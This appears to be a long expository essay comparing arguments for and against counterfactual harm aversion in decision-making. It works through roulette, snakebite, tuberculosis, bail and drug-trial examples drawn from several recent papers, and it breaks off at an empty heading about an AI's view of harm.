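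Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the problem to utilities that depend on outcomes that never happened, which they say violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They illustrate the violation with two lotteries. One pays $100 60% of the time. The other pays $100 half the time and otherwise leads to a second lottery with a 20% chance of $100, so it also pays out 60% of the time. An agent that deducts 10% for uncertainty at each stage values the simple lottery at 0.54 and the two-stage lottery, which incurs the deduction twice, at 0.531. They add that a rule like this may still be appropriate in some settings, and that simple examples help show which.

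### Chance in the gun and traits in the patient

One such setting has the same numbers as the roulette game. A snakebite is fatal without treatment, and the current antidote works for everyone except the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails only for the 1/7 with a different, independent condition. Doctors cannot test for either condition and can give only one antidote. Of every 420 patients, switching to the new antidote would again save 60 who would have died with the current one and kill 50 who would have lived.

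Gelman and Mikhaeil think someone could reasonably refuse the new antidote but not the seven-chamber gun. In the snakebite case, each patient's fate under each antidote is a fixed fact about that patient, so the switch harms 50 particular people. In the roulette case, the outcome depends on the spin of the cylinder, so the switch harms no particular people.

They fix this by averaging over chance within each person before comparing outcomes. Every player has a 5/6 chance of surviving with the old gun and a 6/7 chance with the new one. The switch therefore improves everyone's chance by 1/42, and their rule gives it a positive score of 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84. (The article prints the old gun's survival probability as 1/6 at one point, but the calculation uses 5/6.) The switch also raises the harm-penalised utility, because a player whose chances improve suffers no harm. The snakebite case has no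 chance within each person to average over, so the agent still refuses the new antidote if λ is above 0.2.

The remedy would not remove the difference between treatments 1 and 2 in the medical example. Suppose the fatal reaction to treatment 2 is pure chance, with a 20% probability for every patient, while robustness remains a fixed trait. Treatment 2 then lowers robust patients' chance of survival from 100% to 80%. Half of patients are robust, so the expected harm is still 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while treatment 1 still harms nobody. But if recovery without treatment were also pure chance, either treatment would raise every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%, and neither would do any harm.

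Someone therefore has to decide what counts as chance and what counts as a trait. Gelman and Mikhaeil give an example where this is unclear. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it can arrange to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's fate is fixed in advance, as with the snakebite, but the numbers are unrelated to any relevant trait of the customers. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating the loss as chance. In medicine, they expect a mixture of chance and traits. For example, a headache drug might never work for patients with migraine and work some of the time for everyone else.

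The distinction may also matter less to patients than to whoever judges the decision afterwards. A bitten patient who doesn't know their own genes has a 1/6 chance of dying with the current antidote and a 1/7 chance with the new one, the same odds as the roulette player. If the patient only wants to live, the new antidote is better, wherever the uncertainty comes from.

### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

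The roulette case has two options. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud look for problems with harm aversion when there are three. In their hypothetical example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. Doctors can leave it untreated, give strong antibiotics with unpleasant side effects, or give weak antibiotics with no side effects. If the antibiotics do not cure a patient, the patient develops a drug-resistant infection. The table gives the probability and utility of each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 6 (best) for utility.

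| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cured, with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cured, without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Average utility** | | **3.5** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

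Sawant and Stensrud count a patient as harmed if the new treatment leaves them worse off than the current one would have, however small the difference. Doctors switch if the new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms. No patient gets the same outcome from two different options, so everyone who does not benefit from a switch is harmed by it.

| Switch | Patients who benefit if outcomes are independent | Range compatible with trial results |
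|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 58% | 50% to 67% |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 58% | 50% to 67% |
| From weak antibiotics to no treatment | 69% | 67% to 83% |

Doctors who follow this rule switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from a well-known puzzle about dice. Each option is like a six-sided die. The die for no treatment has faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4; the die for strong antibiotics has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5; and the die for weak antibiotics has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6. Each die usually beats one of the other two and usually loses to the other.

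Knowing the joint distribution would not help. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients do at least as well as sicker ones under every option. (The article misprints one group's outcome with weak antibiotics, and the table corrects it.)

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
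| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the three switches benefits exactly two-thirds of these patients, so the circle is as strong as it can be.

Giving harm enough extra weight ends the cycle. If each harmed patient counts for more than twice as much as each patient who benefits, doctors never make either switch to antibiotics, whatever the joint distribution. If outcomes are independent, they make neither switch once the weight exceeds 1.4.

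### Counting harms or measuring them

Richens and colleagues measure the size of each harm instead of counting harmed patients, and they compare every option with the same default. With no treatment as the default and independent outcomes, strong antibiotics do harm only when a patient who would have had a latent infection develops the extensively resistant kind, which lowers their utility from 4 to 2. Weak antibiotics do harm only when such a patient develops the multidrug-resistant kind, which lowers it from 4 to 3. The expected harms are:

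strong antibiotics: 5/6 × 1/2 × 2 = 0.83

weak antibiotics: 5/6 × 5/6 × 1 = 0.69

no treatment: 0

All three options have an average utility of 3.5, so their harm-penalised scores are 3.5 − 0.83λ for strong antibiotics, 3.5 − 0.69λ for weak antibiotics and 3.5 for no treatment. For any positive λ, the agent ranks no treatment first, weak antibiotics second and strong antibiotics last. The ranking cannot be circular because each option gets a single score. A blog post, *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), makes the converse point that any statistical test that never produces a circular ranking must reduce each group's results to one number and compare the numbers.

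Sawant and Stensrud recognise that their measure ignores the size of each harm, so that avoiding death counts for no more than avoiding side effects, and they give this as the reason for the circle. This drawback comes from counting harms, though they attribute it to counterfactual harm in general. The two approaches agreed for treatments 1 and 2 only because every harm there was a death.

Ranking the options by expected utility, as Sawant and Stensrud propose, also avoids circular rankings, but the order depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with an average of 6, followed by weak antibiotics with 5 and no treatment with 4.2. If the utilities are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. The harm-penalised utility also depends on these values. With the first set, an agent whose default is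 no treatment prescribes strong antibiotics if λ is below 2.2 and no treatment if λ is higher.

### When the default moves

Preferences can become circular again if the default changes between comparisons. The table gives the expected harm of each option against each default, again with utilities from 1 to 6 and independent outcomes.

| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of weak antibiotics | Harm of strong antibiotics |
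|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 0.69 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Strong antibiotics | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |

Because the average utilities are equal, the agent prefers the default in every comparison. Suppose the default is strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment, weak antibiotics when the alternative is strong ones, and no treatment when the alternative is weak antibiotics. The agent's preferences then form a cycle. It would pay a small fee for each swap, so whoever sets the defaults could use it as a money pump.

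The more natural way to move the default is to set it to the current treatment, as Sawant and Stensrud do. A harm-averse agent that measures harm against this default never returns to an option it has left. It switches only if the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm, so average utility rises with every switch. In the tuberculosis example, it keeps whichever option it began with.

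If this kind of agent would switch from A to B and from B to C, it would also switch directly from A to C. The direct switch gains as much utility as the two steps combined, and it cannot do more harm, because no one can lose more from it than the sum of their losses in the two steps. This assumes that the agent uses one joint distribution for all three options. The tuberculosis example is therefore a sound objection to counting harms, but it does not show that the objective in *Counterfactual Harm* is intransitive.

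### Preferences over what might have happened

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) give a more general defence in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They argue that harm-averse preferences satisfy all four axioms if we describe the results of a decision by both the realised outcome and the potential outcomes that did not occur. For example, we would replace "the player died" with "the player switched guns and died, but would have lived with the old gun".

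With λ = 1, each full description of what happens after a switch has a fixed value.

| Result of switching | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | 36/42 | 1 |
| Dies, and would have died with the old gun | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies, but would have lived with the old gun | 5/42 | −1 |

The average is 31/42, compared with 35/42 for keeping the old gun. This is an ordinary expected utility, calculated over richer descriptions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not depend on what the descriptions contain, so it applies here. Koch and colleagues state the general result that a preference over decisions and full sets of potential outcomes satisfies the four axioms if and only if some expected counterfactual utility represents it.

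The axioms can fail if we look only at realised outcomes. Koch and colleagues illustrate this with the Allais paradox, a pattern in people's choices between gambles. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is a one-in-four chance of playing the first pair, so these choices violate the independence axiom if only money matters. They can be consistent for someone who also feels regret, because a person who gambles on the $4,000 in the first pair and loses knows that they gave up a certain $3,000, while a person who loses in the second pair would probably have got nothing from the other gamble either.

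Koch and colleagues show that the two sides disagree about a fifth axiom, which says that what would have happened under other actions is irrelevant. If we add it to the other four, the only preferences left are those of ordinary utility functions. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept something like this axiom for the roulette game, and Richens and colleagues reject it. The other four axioms do not settle whether to accept it.

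### The judge's version of the roulette game

To show that the roulette verdict can be reasonable, Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a bail decision. A judge can release an arrestee before trial or impose cash bail, which may keep the arrestee in jail. Under release, 5/6 of arrestees are not rearrested for a new crime before trial, compared with 6/7 under bail. If the outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. Koch and colleagues argue that the judge may choose release because harm from state coercion deserves more weight than the crimes that coercion prevents.

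Many people would find that choice reasonable, but it doesn't require a counterfactual objective. Coercion burdens everyone on whom the judge imposes bail, including people whose rearrest it neither prevents nor causes. An ordinary objective can represent this burden with a fixed penalty for imposing bail. If avoiding a rearrest is worth 1, any penalty above 1/42 (about 0.024) makes release the better choice. Koch and colleagues mention such a penalty as an example of how ordinary utilities also depend on the setting. A counterfactual penalty is necessary only for a judge who particularly minds the rearrests that bail causes, and the example gives little reason to single those out.

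An earlier version of their article used the example of a physician who prefers standard care because of the principle "do no harm". Mikhaeil (2026) replies in *The Application Matters* that this principle is a poor basis for a utility function. It does not come from the Hippocratic Oath, and its origin is obscure. The closest passage in the Hippocratic writings tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads this as a commitment to each patient by a professional whose job is to help, not as a rule for weighing deaths against each other. On this view, the patient should help weigh benefits against risks, so a physician or statistician should not set the weight alone.

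### Menus and contexts

Koch and colleagues accept that the tuberculosis circle is real if we ask only which treatment a doctor would choose from each pair. They call this a menu-dependent projection, because it turns preferences over potential outcomes into a ranking of treatments using only the options on offer. If we count giving strong antibiotics instead of nothing as a different item from giving them instead of weak ones, the three comparisons involve six items. These can be ranked consistently by the share of patients who do better than they would with the alternative.

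| Treatment given, and the alternative | Patients who do better than with the alternative |
|---|---|
| No treatment, instead of weak antibiotics | 69% |
| Strong antibiotics, instead of no treatment | 58% |
| Weak antibiotics, instead of strong antibiotics | 58% |
| No treatment, instead of strong antibiotics | 42% |
| Strong antibiotics, instead of weak antibiotics | 42% |
| Weak antibiotics, instead of no treatment | 31% |

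This formally restores transitivity, but it is little help to a doctor who must choose among all three options. The top-ranked item is "no treatment when the alternative is weak antibiotics", which this doctor cannot choose because strong antibiotics are also available. Koch and colleagues also show that circular choices are hard to avoid. A rule for choosing from pairs that treats both options alike avoids circles under every joint distribution only if it makes the same choices as an ordinary utility function.

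The recommended method for a doctor with three options is a context-dependent projection. It uses one utility function and one joint distribution that cover all the options, including unavailable ones. Each option gets one score, so the order is always transitive. The harm-penalised utility with a fixed default works this way, which is why it produced no cycle of preferences.

The drawback is that a change in one option can reverse the ranking of two others. In Koch and colleagues' example, an agent prefers a certain success to a coin flip when a third gamble has a 25% chance of paying off, but prefers the coin flip when that chance is 75%. The utility function in that example is contrived, but harm-averse agents do something similar. Their preference between treatments 1 and 2 can depend on the default, even when the default is a third option that nobody intends to use.

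### Whether averaging first is a better fix

Koch and colleagues also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy of averaging over chance first. They point out that treating outcomes as random changes nothing by itself, because the joint distribution of outcomes in the population stays the same. Putting each person's chances into a formula designed for definite outcomes does change the recommendation, but more than one formula fits. Let p be the chance of surviving with the old gun and r the chance with the new one.

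| Score for switching | Result for the two guns |
|---|---|
| 0.5 × (r − p) if r is higher, and r − p if it is lower | 1/84 |
| 0.5 if r is higher, and −1 if it is lower | 0.5 |
| 0.5 × (1 − p) × r − p × (1 − r) | −1/21 |

All three formulas agree whenever p and r are 0 or 1, but the third still rejects the safer gun. Koch and colleagues compare the second and third and attribute the second to Gelman and Mikhaeil, who in fact use the first. The ambiguity is real, but Gelman and Mikhaeil do choose a formula, and it is a natural one. It compares the two utilities and weights the difference, as the definition of harm in *Counterfactual Harm* does.

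A more serious criticism is that averaging first can violate the independence axiom. In an example from Koch and colleagues, treating a population scores zero whether the treatment kills everyone or saves 40% and kills 60%. The harm-penalised utility has a similar problem if we average over whole groups. Suppose λ = 1 and there are three groups of equal size. The treatment saves everyone in group C, all of whom would otherwise die.

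| Patients treated | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment | Score for treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 50% | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| Group B | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Groups A and C together | 50% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Groups B and C together | 5% | 55% | 0.55 |

Treating group B scores higher than treating group A. Adding group C to both reverses this order, because the lives the treatment saves in group C mask the deaths it causes in group A. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

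The reversal disappears if we average only over chance within each person, as Gelman and Mikhaeil intend, and then add up the results. If everyone within a group has the same chances, groups A and C together score 0.50 and groups B and C together score 0.55, so the order stays the same. Koch and colleagues' criticism applies to a broader version of the remedy, which averages over everyone with the same recorded characteristics. The narrower version avoids this problem between people, but it still depends on how we distinguish chance from traits.

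That line can be hard to draw. Gelman gives the example of a wild herb in a discussion with the researcher Ang Yu, which appears on Gelman's blog alongside the post *Problems with the "Do no harm" principle in the presence of uncertainty* (2026). One sample may contain more of the active ingredient than another, the ingredient may work only for some people, and even for them it may not work every time. Gelman thinks modellers choose what to treat as random partly for convenience. That choice can determine whether a harm-averse agent refuses a treatment that would save more lives.

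### A coherent preference for more deaths

Koch and colleagues' theorem shows that harm aversion is consistent. But it shows the same for a negative λ, with which an agent would give up utility to do more harm. The axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, and many preferences that nobody should act on meet that requirement.

The original complaint about the roulette game therefore still applies. With λ = 1, the agent keeps the six-chamber gun, and ten more of the 420 players die than if it switched. If the players care only about surviving, they would all choose the switch beforehand, because it improves everyone's odds. An agent that refuses the switch overrides their unanimous choice in order to avoid harming 50 players whom nobody can identify in advance. The same applies to snakebite patients who don't know which genetic conditions they have.

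Some people may want such an agent. A patient might find it worse to die from a drug than from a disease, and accept a slightly lower chance of survival to avoid being killed by the drug. Koch and colleagues argue that statisticians should find the best decision for a given utility function and let the decision-maker choose the function. Gelman accepts that counterfactual utilities can describe how people feel, but rejects them as a standard for institutional decisions. These positions are compatible when a patient chooses a harm aversion for their own treatment, but conflict when a hospital or a software designer chooses one for patients who only want to live.

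A harm-averse agent never gives up more than λ units of utility for each unit of harm it avoids, so λ limits how much worse off the agent can leave the people it serves. With λ = 0.1, it would accept the seven-chamber gun. With λ = 1, it would refuse a switch that saved 99 people and killed 50, so 49 more people would die than if it had used the switch.

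## A drug trial read with and without counterfactuals

A doctor who accepts that harm deserves extra weight still needs to estimate it. Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Scott Mueller propose doing so by combining a randomised trial with records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In their 2023 example, a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease has nearly the same average effect in men and women, yet the combined data imply that it kills some men and no women. Dawid and Senn rework the figures to argue against the whole approach.

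In the trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, whether they are men or women. The drug therefore saves 28 more patients in every hundred than it kills. It cannot kill more than the 21 who would live without it, so the trial alone is consistent with the drug killing anywhere from 0 to 21% of patients and saving from 28% to 49%.

Outside the trial, 70% of each sex chose to take the drug. Their results differed.

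| Per 100 patients who chose for themselves | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and survived | 19 | 49 |
| Took the drug and died | 51 | 21 |
| Declined the drug and survived | 21 | 21 |
| Declined the drug and died | 9 | 9 |
| **Survivors** | **40** | **70** |

If every man took the drug, 49 in 100 would survive, but 70 in 100 survive when men choose for themselves. Only the men who decline the drug are treated differently in the two situations, so at least 21 in 100 men would survive without the drug but die with it. The trial has already shown that this number cannot be above 21, so the drug harms exactly 21% of men.

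### What each group would do with and without the drug

The calculation for women takes one more step, which assumes that the trial and the records cover the same kinds of people, so that 70 of every 100 women in each arm of the trial would have chosen the drug if asked.

In the arm without the drug, 21 women in 100 survive. According to the records, all 21 are among the 30 who would decline the drug, so none of the 70 who want it survive without it. In the arm with the drug, 49 survive. Of these, 19 are women who want the drug, so the other 30 must be all 30 women who would decline it. The same subtraction for men completes the table.

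| Group, per 100 of each sex | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug | Killed by the drug | Saved by the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 women who want the drug | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 30 women who would decline it | 21 | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| 70 men who want the drug | 0 | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| 30 men who would decline it | 21 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

The last two columns are exact because in every row the outcome of one option is certain. For example, no woman who wants the drug would survive without it, so it cannot harm any of them. Dawid and Senn prove that trial data and records of choices give an exact figure only when this is true of both groups.

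They also give an example where the data only narrow the harm to a range. The trial results stay the same, but of every 100 patients who choose for themselves, 20 take the drug and survive, 50 take it and die, 10 decline and survive, and 20 decline and die. Subtracting as before, 11 of the 70 who want the drug would survive without it, and 29 of the 30 who would decline it would survive with it. The drug could kill up to 11 patients in the first group and 1 in the second. It therefore kills between 0 and 12% of patients and saves between 28% and 40%.

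### Deciding on predicted outcomes

Suppose a man needs treatment and the doctor doesn't know whether he would have chosen the drug. Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who requires three units of benefit for each unit of harm, which corresponds to a harm aversion of 2. The drug saves 49 men in a hundred and kills 21. This doctor withholds it because 49 is less than the required 3 × 21 = 63. As a result, 21% of such men survive, instead of the 49% who would have survived with the drug. A doctor with any harm aversion above 1.33 would also withhold it.

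Dawid and Senn think that a doctor should instead predict how patients like this one would fare under each available action and choose the action with the best predicted outcome. No other rule that uses the same information about patients leaves more of them alive, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how a rule that does worse could be ethical.

Their second argument is that the counterfactual quantities are unknowable. A doctor cannot observe what would have happened under the other treatment, even afterwards. In their view, it makes sense to speak of a definite answer only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics fix everything that follows, and even then doctors would lack the information to work it out.

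A third argument is that the doctor gains nothing by guessing the value of an unobserved trait that affects the patient's survival. Averaging the survival rates over the trait's possible values gives the overall survival rate, which the doctor already knew. The same is true if the unobserved trait is the pair of potential outcomes.

That last step is correct for survival, but it assumes that only survival counts. If a death caused by the drug is worse than one from the disease, averaging over the pairs leaves an extra term, λ times the share of men whom the drug kills, which is not a function of the survival rates. The argument about maximising survivors makes the same assumption. Both arguments show what a harm-averse doctor gives up, but not that the doctor is wrong to care about harm.

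The two kinds of doctor agree if they can ask each man what he would choose. Men who would choose the drug have a 70% chance of surviving with it and none without it, and for men who would decline it the chances are reversed. Giving each man his choice saves 70 in a hundred and harms nobody, so both doctors would do it. Both would recommend the drug to all women, since 49% survive that way and only 40% survive when women choose for themselves.

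### Whether the two sets of data match

The subtraction assumes that the same kinds of people appear in the trial and in the records. Dawid and Senn doubt that this ever holds. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, in which some centres randomly assigned patients to lumiracoxib or naproxen and others to lumiracoxib or ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, but the patients at the two sets of centres differed in important ways from the start, and the results for lumiracoxib itself also differed. Patients in a trial and patients in ordinary medical records are likely to differ more.

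Using the trial alone also requires assuming something about whom its results apply to, as Dawid and Senn acknowledge. But to decide whether to treat, a doctor who maximises survival needs only the sign of the average effect to carry over from the trial to the patient. Mueller and Pearl's calculation also requires that the survival rates themselves carry over, along with the share of patients who want the drug.

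Mueller and Pearl's numbers are also at the edge of what is possible. If 46% of treated men had survived in the trial instead of 49%, the calculation would give minus three survivors among the 30 men who decline, which would show that the two sources don't match. A trial with 1,000 men on the drug would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for that survival rate. If 52% had survived, the estimated share of men killed by the drug would still be between 18% and 21%, so the conclusion that it kills many men does not depend on the exact figures.

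### Testing patients before treating them

Asking patients what they want helps in this example only because their answers reveal how they would respond to treatment. Dawid and Senn generally advise measuring traits that reveal this, whether preferences or lab results. The example of the two treatments that each save 80% of patients shows how much such measurements can help.

Suppose doctors have a test for robustness, the trait that lets half of patients recover untreated. The survival rates are then:

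| | Robust patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 100% | 0% |
| Treatment 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 80% |

An agent that maximises survival gives treatment 2 to every patient except the robust ones. Of every 100 patients, 90 survive instead of 80. Compared with no treatment, nobody suffers harm, because a treatment can harm only someone who would have lived without it. An agent with any degree of harm aversion would make the same choices.

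The test also resolves the example of drugs A and B if the agent may leave patients untreated. The agent leaves robust patients untreated and gives the others whichever drug saved more patients like them in a trial. In the low-harm environment that is drug B, which saves 80% of them, compared with 70% for drug A. In the high-harm environment it is drug A, which saves 90%. The agent harms nobody in either environment, although it considers only survival.

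A less accurate test still prevents most of the harm. Suppose it classifies 90% of robust patients and 90% of the others correctly. An agent that maximises survival gives treatment 1 to the 50 patients in a hundred who test as robust, and 48 of them survive. It gives treatment 2 to the other 50, and 40 survive. Five of those 50 are robust, and treatment 2 kills one of the five on average, so the expected harm falls from 10% to 1%. A harm-averse agent would switch that group to treatment 1 only if its harm aversion were above 8, because eight fewer patients would survive. Without the test, any positive harm aversion would make it prefer treatment 1.

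With an accurate test, a designer could even write the harm penalty as a fixed rule that deducts λ whenever a robust patient dies. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because each patient's outcome without treatment is then known in advance, much like the value of the investor's cash.

The choice of default still matters. If the default is treatment 1, then out of every 100 patients overall, giving treatment 2 to those who are not robust benefits 16 and harms 6, who are allergic to treatment 2 and would have responded to treatment 1. An agent with a harm aversion above 1.67 would therefore refuse the switch, even though switching saves ten more lives. To remove this conflict, doctors would also need to test for the allergy or for resistance.

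### More deaths, and no way to check them

*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, by Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, argues that when treatments are chosen by a counterfactual utility, "in general, more people will die". (Stensrud is also an author of *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*.) Choosing this way is equivalent to minimising deaths under extra constraints, while the ordinary approach minimises deaths with no constraints, and adding a constraint can never improve the best achievable result.

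The reasoning is sound, but it allows for cases in which harm aversion loses no lives. Preferring treatment 1 to treatment 2 loses none, and neither does any other choice on which the two approaches agree. But in Mueller and Pearl's example, for every hundred men of unknown preference, a doctor with a harm aversion of 2 gives up 28 lives to avoid causing 21 deaths.

Supporters of counterfactual utilities can answer that these deaths are not equally bad. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that nobody can find out which deaths are worse, so patients cannot learn how well a decision turned out by their own standard, and officials cannot compare two policies by looking at the results. Patients may still choose by such a standard, but a government that adopts it imposes an unverifiable belief on everyone else. How serious this problem is depends on what doctors can measure. If a test shows that a patient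 was certain to recover untreated, a death from the treatment is plainly a harm.

Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether medicine and law already use the counterfactual notion. When trials show that a new treatment is no worse than the standard one, a doctor who prescribes either has met the standard of care, even if each kills some patients whom the other would have saved. In American malpractice cases, courts do consider whether a patient would have avoided injury "but for" the doctor's actions. But if courts require certainty about this, as Sarvet and Stensrud read the case law, then the patient must have been certain to do well under one option and badly under the other. Ordinary predictions of the outcome under each option are enough to establish that. The argument would fail if a court required only that causation be more likely than not, since deciding that can require a counterfactual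 probability.

### When both approaches detect the same harm

Mueller and Pearl responded that an analysis without counterfactuals would miss the danger to men, because it would show only that the drug raises survival from 21% to 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that this comparison lets only the counterfactual analysis use the records of patients' choices. An analyst who groups men by what they would choose and compares only average outcomes finds that the drug lowers survival from 70% to zero among those who would decline it.

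They then prove that the two approaches always agree about harm, given Mueller and Pearl's assumptions. The counterfactual approach detects harm if the data imply that the drug kills at least some patients who would otherwise have lived. The interventionist approach detects harm if the data imply that the drug lowers average survival, either overall or among patients with the same preference.

The reason for the agreement is visible in the formula for the smallest harm that the combined data allow:

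smallest harm = Σ (share of patients in group) × max{0, survival without the drug − survival with it}

The sum has one term for patients who want the drug and one for those who would decline it. For men it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The total is above zero exactly when the drug lowers survival in at least one of the groups, which is the condition used in the interventionist approach. The same reasoning applies with trial data alone, where all patients form a single group.

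This result therefore concerns whether the data can prove any harm, not how much harm there is. Treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80%, so neither approach detects harm, yet 10% of patients die because of the treatment and would have recovered without it. Drug A also passes both checks, whether it harms 5% of patients or 15%.

The agreement result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because choosing the less harmful of two drugs requires comparing amounts of harm. In the environments used to prove the theorem, the trial shows no harm under either approach, and neither approach identifies the less harmful drug. Records of patients' choices might help, but only if the choices are related to the hidden traits. If patients' choices are unrelated to their robustness or allergies, those who want the drug and those who decline it have the same survival rates as the whole trial, so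 the records add no information.

Sarvet and Stensrud also write that people on both sides will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings". This holds for Mueller and Pearl's men when the doctor knows what each man wants. More generally, they prove that whenever the combined data determine the exact amount of harm and that amount is positive, the drug either cannot harm anyone or cannot help anyone within each preference group. Knowing the patient's preference therefore removes the doctor's trade-off. Without that knowledge the trade-off remains, and the two sides can detect the same harm but choose differently.

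### Which objectives trial data can support

By Koch and Imai's theorem, ideal trial data are enough to compare policies exactly when the loss is additive. In symbols, the loss from a decision d must have the form:

loss(d) = w₀(d, Y_0) + w₁(d, Y_1) + … + c(Y_0, Y_1, …)

Each w depends on the decision and one potential outcome. The term c can depend on all the potential outcomes together, but it is the same for every decision. If the loss can be written without c, the data identify each policy's expected loss, not only the differences between policies.

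If the loss is additive, a trial is enough to determine the difference in expected loss between two policies. The average of each w depends only on the distribution of one potential outcome, which we can learn from a trial, and c cancels when we subtract one policy's loss from the other's. If the loss is not additive, two populations can have identical trial results even though the difference in expected loss between some pair of decisions is not the same in both.

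The harm term fails the condition. When utility is survival, the harm of action a to one person is:

Y_0 × (1 − Y_a) = Y_0 − Y_0Y_a

The product Y_0Y_a equals 1 for people who would live either way, and its average is their share of the population. For drug A, that share is 45% in the low-harm environment, 40% in the middle one and 35% in the high-harm one, though the trial results are the same in all three.

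The average of a sum of separate terms would not vary like this, so no such sum can replace the product. We also cannot move the product into c, because the product changes with the decision. It is Y_0Y_A for drug A, Y_0Y_B for drug B and Y_0 for the default.

With two options, every additive loss has an equivalent ordinary loss, because any regret about the option not taken can be moved into the score for taking that option. With three options there may be no equivalent, as in the case of the judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee.

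A crime costs 1, supervision 0.03 and detention 0.3, as in Koch and Imai's numerical illustration. Detention prevents all crime. Suppose the judge also adds a regret of 0.4 for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, another 0.4 if that person would have committed none under supervision, and 0.04 for supervising someone who would have committed none if released. In both columns of the table, 45% of arrestees would commit no crime under supervision.

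| Expected loss | 20% would commit no crime if released | 40% would commit no crime if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Supervise | 0.588 | 0.596 |
| Detain | 0.560 | 0.640 |

The judge detains arrestees in the first population and supervises them in the second. Supervision and detention each have the same results in both populations, so any ordinary loss must rank those two options the same way in both. The judge still needs only trial data. Koch and Imai describe the difference as one of accuracy and difficulty. An ordinary loss depends on whether the chosen option worked, while an additive one can also depend on how many of the other options would have worked.

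Trial data still cannot determine the extra penalty for crimes that supervision would have prevented. In the illustration, 25% of arrestees would commit a crime if released but not if supervised, though the same outcome rates are compatible with any share from 5% to 45%.

### Whether chance is always hidden determinism

Dawid and Senn's doubts about potential outcomes also raise the question of whether their joint distribution exists at all, which better data would not settle. In Pearl's framework, when a causal model leaves some outcomes to chance, we can add hidden variables that fix how each person would respond to every action. The joint distribution then always exists, even if nobody knows it. Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that such variables do not always correspond to anything real.

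In a simplified version of the argument, a cause has three possible states, none of which can be divided into finer ones, and the outcome always matches the state. Suppose a model records only whether the cause is in state 1. If it isn't, the outcome is 2 or 3, and the model can give only a probability for each. We could make the model deterministic by adding a hidden variable that determines whether the outcome is 2 or 3. But Beckers requires that every variable in a model can take any of its values whatever the values of the others. The hidden variable would therefore need at least two possible values when the cause is in state 1 too, which would divide state 1 into finer states and contradict the original assumption.

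Beckers accepts the obvious reply, that recording the state itself as a finer variable would work here, but thinks nobody has a general test for when a model's variables are fine enough. People have never decided how concepts such as inflation or civil war correspond to a more detailed description of the world. But his example relies on some domains having a finest level of description, so someone who denies that can resist the example.

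Unlike Dawid, Beckers doesn't conclude that counterfactuals are meaningless. He proposes that if a model includes every relevant cause and only real variables, we should treat the potential outcomes as independent given those causes. Every counterfactual probability then has a single value. For people alike in all the relevant causes, the harm of a treatment is the share who would live without it multiplied by the share who would die with it.

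In the medical example, this formula gives the right answers, zero for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2, as long as the model includes robustness. If a modeller left robustness out, the formula would give 10% for both.

On this view, the low-harm and high-harm environments cannot differ only in how potential outcomes are correlated. They must differ in some real feature, such as how common the allergy to drug A is among robust patients. An experimenter who measured every such feature could calculate the harm from survival rates. The impossibility theorem would still apply to nearly every agent that treats patients, because almost none can observe all of these features.

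### What an observer can learn about an AI's view of harm

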